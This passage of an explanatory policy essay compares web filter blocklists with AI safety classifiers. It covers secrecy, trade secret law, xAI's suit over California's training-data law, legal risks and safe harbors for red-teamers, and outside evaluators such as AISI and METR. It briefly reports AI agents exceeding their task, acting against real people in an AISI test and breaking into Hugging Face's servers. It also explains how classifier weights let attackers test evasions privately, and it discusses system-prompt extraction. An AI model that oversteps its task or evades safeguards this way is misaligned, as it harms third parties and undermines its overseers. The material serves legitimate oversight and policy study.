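Burt's last worry was that someone like Seth Finkelstein could get N2H2's list and sell it, because no confidentiality agreement would bind him. At a hearing, Finkelstein had asked Burt for permission to send the complete list to the officials on the panel, to prove that he had decrypted it. Burt called this a "spontaneous threat" to distribute the list, which seems inaccurate, since Finkelstein had asked for consent to show it only to a few officials. A confidentiality agreement would have met much of Burt's objection, and N2H2 could have proposed one when Ben Edelman asked for the list in 2002.

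Filter makers were fairly open about their rules. N2H2 published seven pages describing its 42 categories, and SurfControl published six pages on 130. Burt wrote that companies usually regarded these descriptions as marketing. Some companies were less open, and X-Stop's maker refused to give the Loudoun County library its criteria. But outsiders could generally read the rules, though not the entries on the blocklists. Hartmann and colleagues looked for detailed definitions of hate speech and found that several AI moderation services disclose less than the filter makers did.

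### Why attackers gain more from a classifier's secrets

Information about an AI classifier is more useful to an attacker than information about a blocklist, because an attacker can reword a chatbot request in many ways but can't reword a web address, which is either on the list or not. A detailed policy would show which topics the company had left out. The classifier's scores would show whether a new wording had come closer to passing. Someone with the classifier's weights could test wordings on their own machine, where the company would never see the failed attempts.

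Suppose that one attempt in 1,000 gets past a classifier, and that the company closes an account after 20 blocked attempts. The chance that an attacker succeeds before losing the account is about

1 − 0.999²⁰ ≈ 2%.

With a private copy and 5,000 attempts, it would be over 99%. These figures are crude, because attackers learn from their failures and can open new accounts, but they show why a company would want attempts to happen on its own servers, even if it knows its classifier has weaknesses.

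Security engineers tend to distrust protection that depends on keeping a system's design secret. The cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures the equipment, so that only the key has to be secret. This argument partly applies to classifiers. A classifier that works only because nobody has read its policy will fail once somebody guesses the policy or an employee leaks it, and secrecy also stops friendly researchers from finding the gaps first. But a classifier has no equivalent of a cipher's key, which is short and which its owner can change in minutes. A classifier's weights contain everything an attacker would want, and replacing them takes retraining. Anthropic took up to two months to replace Fable 5's biology classifier. Keeping the weights secret therefore gives a company useful time, more than keeping the policy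 secret does, since attackers can infer much of the policy from refusals.

Some of the material would be dangerous even if nobody used it to evade anything. Readers learn nothing from a policy that forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals, but they might learn quite a lot from one that separated the critical steps of making a weapon from routine laboratory work, because it would reveal which steps worry experts. The training examples could be more dangerous, since those that Sharma and colleagues used included machine-written answers to harmful queries, and any accurate ones could amount to instructions. Burt's directory argument works much better here than it did for pornography, which was easy to find without a blocklist.

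This reason for secrecy applies only to dangerous topics, though. A company that screens for weapons, harassment and gambling has a good reason to hide its weapons examples, but that reason does not apply to its harassment and gambling examples.

Privacy is a very good reason for AI companies not to publish chatbot logs, and withholding them protects users as well as the company. The logs contain what users wrote, which may include someone's medical history or business plans, and deleting the name won't always hide who the person is. A school filter's log mostly records web addresses. Blocklists held almost nothing private, so filter makers could not use privacy as a reason for hiding them.

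### Trade secrets on a disk and on a server

Companies usually turn to trade secret law when they fear that a competitor will copy them. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), federal and California law apply much the same test: the owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and the information must have economic value because it is secret.

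An unpublished blocklist probably qualified as a trade secret. Competitors would have paid for it, and N2H2 protected its list with physical security and confidentiality terms. A classifier's weights would very likely qualify too. An error rate is a harder case. Disclosing a bad figure could hurt the company, since a competitor could quote it in advertising, but customers have an interest in knowing how often a product fails.

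Even a valid trade secret does not give its owner a monopoly. The law forbids people to obtain the secret by improper means, such as theft, bribery or breaking a promise of confidentiality. Working it out from a lawfully bought product is normally allowed, and both the federal and the California statutes say that reverse engineering is not improper in itself. This helped people who studied filters in the 1990s, because the list was on a disk they owned and decrypting it carried little risk under trade secret law alone. N2H2 had to rely on its license and the ban on breaking digital locks to prevent decryption.

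Outsiders cannot take apart a model that runs on a company's server. To obtain the weights, they would have to break into the server or persuade an employee to leak them, and the law treats both as improper. They could collect the classifier's decisions and train an imitation on them, but the imitation would not contain the written policy and might make mistakes on different inputs.

Trade secret law once left researchers a way to check a secret list. They lost it when the lists moved to servers, although no legislature or court had decided that they should. Makers of web filters gained the same protection from inspection when they moved their databases online. Researchers who want to see inside a hosted classifier now need the company's consent or a law that requires access.

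### xAI's challenge to California

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is trying to have a California disclosure law struck down. Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to post a high-level summary of their training data on their websites. The summary must cover at least 12 topics, such as the sources or owners of the data, its approximate size, and any cleaning or processing.

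xAI sued in December 2025. It said that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). That wording closely follows the legal test. In xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the company argued that developers compete by finding good data their competitors don't use, and that the law would give those competitors a "roadmap". It added that consumers care how a model performs and not what went into it. Publication would therefore take its property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids. xAI also claimed that the law compelled speech in violation of the First Amendment and was too vague.

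This is Burt's parasite argument applied to datasets instead of addresses. It is somewhat weaker here because a competitor who read a summary of xAI's data would still have to obtain the data and train a model, whereas N2H2's list was the product itself. The summaries can also be very general. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic posted theirs without suing. If California accepts those summaries as sufficient, xAI will struggle to explain why it has to reveal more.

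On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He accepted that datasets could in theory be trade secrets, but xAI had mostly described what AI companies do in general. PPC Land reports that xAI had acknowledged that many of these companies use overlapping data, and had not alleged that its own datasets were unique or its cleaning methods distinctive. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's complaint about "generalizations and hypotheticals".

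Bernal was more sympathetic to the speech claim. He treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people choose between products, and states may regulate commercial speech more freely than other speech. He found it hard to believe xAI's argument that no consumer could learn anything useful from them. He seems right even if few consumers read the summaries, since reviewers and researchers can read them and tell everyone else. Marybeth Peters had made much the same point about the few people able to decrypt a blocklist.

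But Judge Bernal did not yet have enough evidence to decide whether the law demanded more than it needed to. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) reports that he wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing". Suspending a law requires more than that, so the ruling leaves open whether AB 2013 is constitutional. Bernal also noted that xAI, which had called the word "dataset" vague, used it throughout its own complaint.

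xAI appealed. In July the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) announced a brief on the other side, arguing that large AI companies control what the public can learn about how their systems are built and how they operate. The Ninth Circuit heard the case on November 18 and had not published a decision by November 28, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

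Even if California won, auditors would learn little about safety classifiers. The law exempts systems used solely for security and integrity, which probably covers a separate safety classifier, if such a classifier counts as generative AI. The case matters more for future laws about classifiers. Sokhansanj explains that a claim for compensation depends partly on whether the company could reasonably expect confidentiality when it developed the information. AB 2013 applies retroactively to models released since 2022, which may help xAI. A legislature could more easily defend an audit requirement that it announced before companies built the classifiers.

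### Policy, weights and logs compared

Bernal wanted to know exactly which information was secret and why it was valuable. An auditor could ask an AI company the same questions about each part of its classifier. The ratings here are rough judgments.

| Part | Commercial value | Security harm if published | Harm if only an auditor sees it | Nearest blocklist equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy text | Low to moderate | Low for general rules, possibly high for detailed weapons rules | Low | Category descriptions, which makers published |
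| Training examples | High | High for weapons, low for most other topics | Low, but weapons examples call for a vetted auditor | Pages that people had sorted to train scoring software |
| Threshold | Low | Low, unless attackers can also see scores | Very low | The score at which a filter blocks a page |
| Weights | High | High | Low if they stay on the company's machines | The decrypted list, though nobody can read weights that way |
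| Decision logs | Moderate | Moderate, and a severe loss of privacy | Moderate, mainly to privacy | School and library logs |
| Error rates | Low, unless they are bad | Low for wrong blocks, higher for missed attacks | Very low | Test results, which makers advertised when they were good |

The weights are valuable partly because Sharma and colleagues built their classifiers by adapting language models. Publishing the classifiers would also have revealed most of what was in those models. A linear probe, by contrast, would be of little use to a competitor without the model it helps protect.

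If competitors copied a safety classifier, they would also hurt its owner less than if they copied a blocklist. N2H2 sold its list, so every copy could lose it a sale, whereas Anthropic sells Claude and uses its biology classifier as a safeguard on that product. If a competitor used the same classifier to stop people from making weapons, Anthropic would lose some of its advantage, but everyone would be safer. This argument doesn't apply to companies that sell moderation as a service, because their position is much closer to N2H2's.

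Companies already publish some of this information. Meta released Llama Guard's categories and weights, and Sharma and colleagues described part of their chemical weapons policy and their choice of threshold. Anthropic and OpenAI publish usage policies that list what customers may not do with their models.

A usage policy is a poor substitute for a classifier policy. Anthropic's "safety margin" blocked requests that the company considered very likely benign, so a biologist who had read and followed the usage policy could still have a request blocked. Companies could publish a classifier's general rules, including any safety margin, and withhold the detailed entries on weapons. Users would then get about as much information as N2H2 gave its customers in its seven pages.

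The case for secrecy is weakest for error rates. Burt reports that in 2002 Websense launched a marketing campaign based on a test that had ranked its list above several competitors', and that N2H2 issued two press releases about favorable studies. Companies that advertise their good accuracy figures will find it hard to argue that such figures are confidential. AI companies have a reason to withhold a detailed breakdown of missed attacks, because it would show attackers where to start. But a table showing how often the classifier wrongly blocks virologists, nurses or security staff would help attackers very little and be useful to the people it blocks.

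### Publishing a secret and showing it to an auditor

Most of these arguments are about publication. xAI's roadmap is dangerous because competitors can read it on a website. An attacker can't tune requests against a policy that only an auditor has seen, and a user's medical history is much less exposed if one examiner reads it under a duty of confidentiality. A trade secret normally stays protected when it is shown to someone who has signed a confidentiality agreement, because the law requires only reasonable measures to keep it secret. Companies share secrets with suppliers and accountants on the same terms.

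An inspection is possible even when the material is dangerous. The images and videos behind NCMEC's list of hashes would do more harm if they leaked than almost any other collection, yet NCMEC let an outside company's moderators review all of them in one of its offices.

Some lawmakers already treat public and confidential disclosure differently. California's SB 53, another AI law, lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish and keeps those secrets out of the government's public reports. Sokhansanj calls such provisions a "safety valve" and accepts that they may undercut transparency. They will if nobody outside the company can check that a redacted passage contains a trade secret.

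Confidential inspection also has drawbacks. Putting a copy of the weights on an auditor's computers creates one more place from which someone could steal them, which is a strong argument for keeping them on the company's own machines. An examiner who learns how one company screens for weapons could later work for another and would still have that knowledge. Training examples about weapons could be dangerous in the hands of even one careless person. Audits also take time from staff who would otherwise be fixing the classifier.

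A company may also have fair grounds for rejecting a particular auditor. N2H2 gave Finkelstein three free trial copies of its filter but refused him a fourth. According to Burt, he had been posting on a message board for N2H2's investors, where he rated the stock a "Strong Sell" and called its buyers "fools". N2H2 had some reason not to trust him with its list, but it could have shown the list to an examiner with no stake in the dispute.

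## What legal risks does an independent tester of AI safeguards run?

A company can refuse to show an auditor its classifier, but it can't easily stop the auditor from opening an ordinary account and testing the classifier from outside. It can close the account, and it might sue. Some of the legal risks are the ones Ben Edelman faced over N2H2's blocklist, such as claims of breach of contract and of illegally breaking digital locks. Testers also have to consider anti-hacking law, because the classifier runs on the company's server. In 2023, supporters of outside testing asked the Copyright Office to exempt it from the ban on breaking digital locks. The Office refused, mainly because it thought the ban posed little threat to testers.

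### The request for an AI exemption

Jonathan Weiss used the same procedure that had produced the blocklist exemption in 2000. He petitioned for permission to get around access controls on generative AI models to study bias. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the security company HackerOne, an advocacy group called the Hacking Policy Council and a group of academics supported Weiss and asked for a broader exemption for "trustworthiness" research, which would also cover harmful output such as sexual imagery and copyright infringement. They feared that the existing exemption for good-faith security research would not protect someone who showed that a model was racist rather than insecure.

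The researchers planned to read a company's content rules, try to get output that broke them, study how the safeguards worked and publish the results. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote to the Office about the value of such work.

Copyright owners and an app developers' association opposed the exemption. The bodies that license the encryption on DVDs and Blu-ray discs worried that it would cover disc players with AI features. Steven Englund, speaking for a coalition of copyright owners, said it could apply to "any computer under the sun". The opponents' better argument was that the researchers' real problem was the companies' terms of service, which the Copyright Office has no power to change.

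Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights, largely agreed with that argument. She considered the research valuable and probably lawful under copyright, but recommended refusing the exemption because it would not remove the obstacles researchers had described. AI companies could still close researchers' accounts, limit their queries and enforce the terms of service. The Librarian of Congress followed her advice in October 2024.

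Supporters had offered two main examples of research that ran into trouble. The first, a study of several chatbots, left Baidu's Ernie out of its main experiment, partly because repeated attempts to get past Ernie's safeguards had led to account suspensions. In the second, the artist Reid Southen reported that the image generator Midjourney reproduced copyrighted pictures. Midjourney banned him and changed its terms to threaten legal action against users who tried to infringe copyright. He opened two more accounts to finish the project, and Midjourney banned those too and kept his subscription fees.

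Perlmutter found no sign that section 1201, which prohibits breaking digital locks, had caused either problem, and she seems right. She was less fair when she played down the harm to Southen because he had completed the work. A researcher with less money or patience might have stopped after the first ban.

She also cited several published studies that had tested chatbots without apparent trouble. But studies that researchers abandoned for fear of a lawsuit don't get published, so the published ones are weak evidence of how many the law deterred. The Office had made a similar mistake in 2006 about the little-used blocklist exemption. Still, the supporters didn't find any researcher who had dropped a project because of section 1201, and they should have found at least one.

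The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a federal agency that the Register must consult, supported an exemption in its letter, *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2024). It argued that researchers might accept the penalty for breaking a user agreement but not the heavier penalties under section 1201, so the legal threat still mattered even when researchers also risked a ban. This is a good argument if section 1201 applies to the research, but Perlmutter thought it mostly did not.

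The supporters' wording would also have caused difficulty, because it covered only tests on a device the researcher had lawfully acquired or on a system whose owner or operator had given permission. A tester of ChatGPT does not own the server, and one who has OpenAI's permission doesn't need an exemption. NTIA proposed dropping these conditions. Perlmutter had "significant reservations" about letting people get around locks on other people's servers, partly because the extra queries could make it harder for companies to offer free or cheap services. That cost seems small for most audits, and testers on paid accounts cover at least some of it.

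### Does a test break a digital lock?

Section 1201 applies to a measure that requires someone to supply information or apply a process, with the copyright owner's authority, before getting access to a work. A password is a standard example. Supporters of the AI exemption said that account requirements, limits on how fast a user can send queries, and the safeguards themselves might count.

Perlmutter agreed that a login system is an access control and that breaking into one could violate section 1201. But the researchers were using valid accounts, including new ones they had opened after a ban. Most district courts that have considered the question have held that using a valid password without permission is not circumvention. Perlmutter said that section 1201 did not cover the researchers' practice, and added in a footnote that she was not endorsing it.

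She did not think rate limits were locks either, because they require users to slow down, not to supply anything. Researchers who waited between requests were mostly complying with the limit. Some spread their requests across several internet addresses, which she thought was probably not circumvention, though she had little evidence.

The safeguards she considered included separate filters that check requests and answers, hidden instructions to the model, and training that makes the model refuse. AI safety classifiers belong to the first type. A classifier requires no key, and almost any question will pass it. In her view, a prompt written to get a forbidden answer reaches the model in the same way as any other prompt, even if it defeats the purpose of the safeguard. It is also unclear which copyrighted work such a prompt would open. Unlike decrypting N2H2's list, which made the list readable,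 getting a forbidden answer from a chatbot doesn't let anyone read the classifier or the model.

NTIA agreed with nearly all of this but disagreed about system prompts, the hidden instructions that developers often give chatbots and may train them not to reveal. NTIA thought that tricking a chatbot into revealing its system prompt would be circumvention, while Perlmutter thought it probably would not be. The disagreement matters to auditors because the system prompt may contain some of the rules the chatbot applies, and extracting it is the closest most outsiders can come to decrypting a blocklist.

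Perlmutter also argued that an exemption could do harm by implying that researchers outside it were breaking the law. This worry is reasonable, but a court could still disagree with her reading of section 1201, and in that case an exemption would have protected researchers.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law called the result good news for people who test AI systems, because anyone threatened under section 1201 could now point to the Register's analysis. Harley Geiger, who co-wrote the Center's article, had represented the Hacking Policy Council at the hearing, so he had some reason to present the refusal as a success. But he and his co-author acknowledged that the analysis covered only common techniques and that researchers still had no safe harbor.

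Breaking encryption to study an AI system for reasons other than security probably remains illegal, according to the Center. Suppose a phone maker stores an encrypted safety classifier on its phones. A researcher looking for a security hole could probably rely on the existing exemption to decrypt it, but one checking whether it blocked gay teenagers' questions about health might not be able to. NTIA had asked Perlmutter to interpret the security exemption broadly enough to cover some trustworthiness research, but she declined, partly because nobody had petitioned to expand it.

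### The 2027 round

Perlmutter invited the researchers to return with better evidence, and the next round opened on June 9, 2026. On October 28, the U.S. Copyright Office announced ten classes of proposed exemptions, with first comments due on December 7, objections on February 22, 2027, and replies on March 22 (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). New exemptions would run from October 2027 to October 2030.

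It is unclear whether any of the ten classes covers AI research. *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (Gayed, 2026), an article for investors, names only six of them: captioning, disc playback, smart TVs, two classes for video games, and repair. None of these six would help someone test a chatbot's safeguards. The deadline for proposing new exemptions was August 24, 2026. If nobody proposed one for AI research by then, its supporters will have to wait for the next round, about three years later.

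The Office intends to renew the security research exemption in its current form. It also plans to renew two exemptions for academic text and data mining. According to Gayed, the Office confirmed that one of these lets researchers break digital locks to compile training data for AI models. Researchers at nonprofit institutions may therefore break a lock to build a model, within that exemption's limits, but they have no similar exemption for studying bias in someone else's model.

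A new petition about online chatbots would probably fail for the same reasons as the last one. A petition about classifiers that companies encrypt and install on customers' devices would have a better chance, because the encryption controls access to the classifier and the researcher owns the device. Supporters would also need to show that section 1201 had stopped someone from studying such a classifier.

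### Contracts and account bans

Before using a chatbot, a tester has to accept the company's terms. In 2024, for example, OpenAI's terms forbade users to reverse engineer its services or bypass their safety measures. Read literally, the ban on bypassing safety measures covers much of what a tester does to check whether a safeguard works. It matters less to someone looking for harmless questions that a filter wrongly blocks, who can send ordinary questions about vaccines or contraception and count the refusals. That person may still break rules on automated queries.

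A company could sue a tester for breach of contract, and American courts have enforced software licenses that banned reverse engineering. But the company would normally have to prove a loss to recover much money, and a few thousand test questions cost little to answer. It can also ban the tester's account immediately, at almost no cost and without going to court.

The Hacking Policy Council told the Copyright Office that companies may ban a researcher's email address, IP address and credit card all at once, and that researchers fear having no chance to appeal. Such a ban can stop several unrelated projects for someone who studies AI for a living. Bans also affect audits that don't involve dangerous material, as when Twitch banned the bots that tested AutoMod.

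*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) is a paper by Shayne Longpre, then a doctoral student at MIT, and colleagues. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) It found that independent research was concentrated on Meta's downloadable models, because researchers can test those locally without losing an account. If so, the public knows most about the safeguards that are easiest to study, which may not be the ones most people encounter.

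### When testing could count as hacking

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main federal law against hacking. It punishes people who access a computer without authorization or exceed their authorized access, and it lets companies sue over some losses. If breaking a website's terms counted as exceeding authorized access, a tester could go to prison for violating rules a company wrote.

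Two court decisions have made that much less likely. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), computer scientists wanted to test hiring websites for discrimination by creating fake profiles of job seekers and employers, which the sites' terms banned. Like Edelman, they went to court before starting. Judge John Bates of the federal district court in Washington, D.C., concluded that their plan would not violate the CFAA, and dismissed the case because that left nothing to decide. The researchers therefore got the kind of answer that Edelman had been refused, although the decision doesn't bind other courts.

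The Supreme Court took up the same law a year later in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a Georgia police sergeant, had accepted money to look up a license plate in a police database that he was allowed to use, but not for that purpose. The Court held 6–3 that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because the law covers entering parts of a computer that are closed to the user, not using open parts for an improper reason.

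A tester who sends questions through a valid account uses a part of the system that the company has opened to customers, so *Van Buren* should protect most black-box tests, even unwelcome ones. But the Court left open whether a contract can close off part of a computer or only a technical barrier can. A company could argue that its terms closed the system to anyone testing its safeguards.

Testers who return after a ban take a larger risk. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that a company had violated the CFAA by continuing to access Facebook's computers after Facebook told it in writing to stop. The court also said that breaking a website's terms was not enough by itself to violate the CFAA. A researcher who opens a new account after a similar letter might violate it too, even though Perlmutter found that new accounts do not violate section 1201, which is part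 of copyright law.

Since 2022 the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the CFAA. But that policy does not stop a company from suing, and research on bias or mistaken blocking may not count as security research. In late 2024 the department was exploring protections for people who report AI flaws, according to the Center.

The table gives rough estimates of the risk in the United States.

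| What the tester does | Ban on breaking digital locks | Company's terms | CFAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends ordinary questions and counts refusals | Very low | Low, unless the terms ban automated queries | Very low |
| Writes prompts meant to defeat a safeguard | Low, in the Register's view | High | Low |
| Opens a new account after a ban | Low, in the Register's view | High | Uncertain, and higher after a written demand to stop |
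| Decrypts a classifier on a device she owns | High, unless the research is about security | High if the license forbids it | Low |
| Breaks into the company's server | High | High | Very high |

### Promises not to sue or ban

Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies make two promises. The first is a legal safe harbor, under which a company would not sue people who test its systems in good faith and follow its rules for reporting what they find. The second is a technical safe harbor, which would protect the testers' accounts. They considered both necessary because a company that promised not to sue testers could still ban them.

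Perlmutter used that point against them, as evidence that section 1201 was not the real obstacle. But the threats of an account ban and a lawsuit can both deter a researcher, and removing one still helps, particularly for someone who could cope with losing an account but couldn't afford a lawyer.

The technical promise is harder to keep because a company's monitoring system receives the same suspicious prompts from a researcher and a criminal, and the criminal can also claim to be doing research. Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or other trusted bodies could vet researchers, or that companies could offer a proper appeal after a suspension. Vetting would help established academics most. Web filter critics such as Seth Finkelstein and Bennett Haselton might have struggled to find an institution to vouch for them, so an appeal open to everyone seems important too.

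*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and another group of colleagues, proposes standard flaw reports, company programs that accept reports of many kinds of flaw, and a shared center that would send each report to every developer it might affect. Filter makers had often corrected only the sites that researchers named. If the center published its reports, outsiders could at least check whether a company had fixed the general problem.

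HackerOne released a standard safe harbor for AI research in January 2026. A company that adopts it promises to treat good-faith testing as authorized, to take no legal action over it and to waive terms of service that conflict with it. Treating the testing as authorized undercuts a claim under the CFAA as well as one for breach of contract. The promise covers only systems that the company owns or controls, so a tester who reaches a model through another company's app would need a promise from that company too.

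Some AI companies had made narrower commitments earlier. OpenAI extended its safe harbor to research on model vulnerabilities and to academic safety research after seeing a draft of Longpre and colleagues' 2024 proposal, and Cohere's rules allowed people to stress-test its models. Anthropic and Meta had safe harbors for security research, but each kept the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. This weakens the protection, because a company is most likely to doubt the good faith of a critic who has just embarrassed it.

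The Center notes that company programs for reporting flaws generally exclude problems unrelated to security. A classifier's refusal to answer harmless questions from nurses or gay teenagers is not a security flaw, so someone who reports it may not be covered by the program's protection. Companies could easily extend these programs to cover wrongly blocked questions, at little risk, because a tester can find them without producing anything dangerous.

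## Who gets inside access to AI safety classifiers today?

A promise not to sue lets testers keep sending questions, but it doesn't give them access to a classifier's policy or logs. To read those, outsiders need an invitation from the company or a law that makes it cooperate. Most inside access has been by invitation, and the people invited have nearly always been looking for dangers that the safeguards miss. European law gives more weight to wrong blocks, but it was written with social media in mind and only partly covers chatbots.

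### Government testers

Two government bodies have probably seen more of AI companies' classifiers than any other outsiders. They are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in November 2023, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. In September 2025 Anthropic said it had given testers from both bodies its classifiers' scores, documents on how the safeguards worked and detailed information about its content policy. OpenAI described similar access for AISI the same month. AISI's testers could see internal policy guidance and the written reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitor, and they sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse.

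The testers had inside access, but they used it to try to get harmful requests through. Neither company described any search for harmless questions that its classifiers blocked. CAISI's agreements with developers focus on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). A nurse's blocked question about drug doses would fall outside that focus.

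The public has mostly had to rely on the companies' own summaries of this work. Earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave NIST access to major new models before and after release, but the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency.

The companies can also stop cooperating. AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*), but it has no legal power to demand a model, so it depends on the developers' goodwill. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that neither company would give AISI its new models to test. It was Anthropic's second refusal within a month.

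In August the AI Security Institute (AISI) had disclosed that AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had taken sustained action against real people, well beyond their task. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access and added real-time monitoring. On October 1 it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most evaluations. A company could reasonably want to see those changes before handing over a stronger model, though that may not be why these two held back. In France, by contrast, the police must send their blocking requests to the inspector even when they would rather not.

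### METR reads Anthropic's risk reports

The most informative outside reviews of an AI company's safety claims have come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. Anthropic publishes long reports on the risks its models pose and has let METR read private versions of some. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines the part of the August 2026 report about models that might pursue aims their developer never intended.

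The reviewers called their review "relatively lightweight" and based it entirely on the internal report. They did not test Anthropic's monitoring systems or sample the logs themselves. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and much less because of the safeguards or the models' training.

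Jurkovic and colleagues also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. After reading them, the reviewers thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This monitoring looks for misconduct by AI systems, which is a different task from deciding whether to answer a student's question about viruses. Still, this is the best evidence so far of what confidential access can add, because someone who read only the public report would have overestimated the monitoring without being able to tell.

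Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but to its credit, it did neither. METR reports only minor changes to wording and methodology after the company's comments. However, readers can't see vetoed reviews, so they can't tell how often companies veto them.

In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR wrote that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. But in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered another document from that month, METR compared the public text with an unredacted version and found the evidence generally clear.

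In November METR published two more documents, based on far more non-public data. The *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The other was the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for this assessment, saying it was confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

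METR was still free to publish its main conclusions. It also published a table of the important evidence, marking what it could and could not discuss, so its readers know how much they have to take on trust, unlike readers of the IWF's 2022 inspection report.

These reviews were about catastrophic risk, so none of them counted wrong blocks. They also didn't replace the company's own checks. According to a blog post on the same August report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that it had missed for eleven months. The discovery led Anthropic to revise an earlier assessment of chemical and biological risk upward, though still to no higher than "low". An examiner with regular access to the logs might have caught the gap sooner. A black-box tester would have had to send dangerous requests to find it, and could have lost an account as a result.

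### A team inside the company

Anthropic has since offered METR much more access. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised embedded outside evaluators "employee-like access". The company had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR's team had started.

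According to a Ukrainian news report by Dmytro Syzov (2026), six METR researchers have company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. METR will publish its own assessments. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can demand redactions in a few categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

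These terms are far better than those of the October review. A team with this access could probably read a classifier's policy, compare it with the training data and look at a sample of decisions. The rule on customer data shouldn't stop it from publishing an error rate, since a percentage reveals nothing about any one user. But the team's job is to assess risks and incidents, and with six people it is unlikely to spend much time on harmless questions that Claude refused.

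Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and the consulting company Accenture. SecureBio would be a sensible choice to check Fable's biology classifier for both missed dangers and wrongful blocks, because it takes biological expertise to recognize both dangerous answers and harmless questions that sound alarming.

### Employees who talk to evaluators

Evaluators who have office space and system access at an AI company still depend on its employees to tell them where to look. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate how its agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. He replied that "talking to METR" was his job.

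OpenAI disputes this, saying that an investigation found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The researchers say in their letter that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. OpenAI hasn't given a more specific account, so outsiders can't judge who is right.

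OpenAI may well have had a legitimate reason for the dismissals, since an evaluation does not entitle every employee to send out whatever they like. Even so, the dismissals could make other employees more cautious. The three researchers said they feared this, and urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let in outside safety monitors. A company could reduce the problem by writing down what staff may tell an evaluator and whom they should ask when they are unsure.

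California law gives such employees limited protection. Its AI safety law, SB 53, covers staff who work on the risk of serious incidents if they report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to act. The law does not include private evaluators such as METR among these recipients.

### What European law requires

The strictest rules in the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) apply to online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 37, each of these companies has to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor can demand all relevant data, enter the premises and question the staff. A platform therefore has to let the auditor examine its moderation classifier, the rules behind it and the record of its decisions.

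The DSA is also unusual in treating wrong blocks as a harm. Platforms must assess how their systems, including content moderation, affect freedom of expression. They must give users reasons for a removal, say whether they used automated tools, and let users appeal. Article 15 also requires them to publish indicators of their automated moderation's accuracy and possible error rate, which the largest platforms must break down by official EU language. A breakdown by language seems very useful given the differences Lipphardt and colleagues found between German and Zulu, though it won't cover Zulu, which isn't an official EU language.

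The article does not specify how to calculate the error rate. For example, a platform could report the share of automated removals that it reversed on appeal, which would miss mistaken removals that nobody appealed. That share might fall because the classifier improved or because the appeal form became harder to find.

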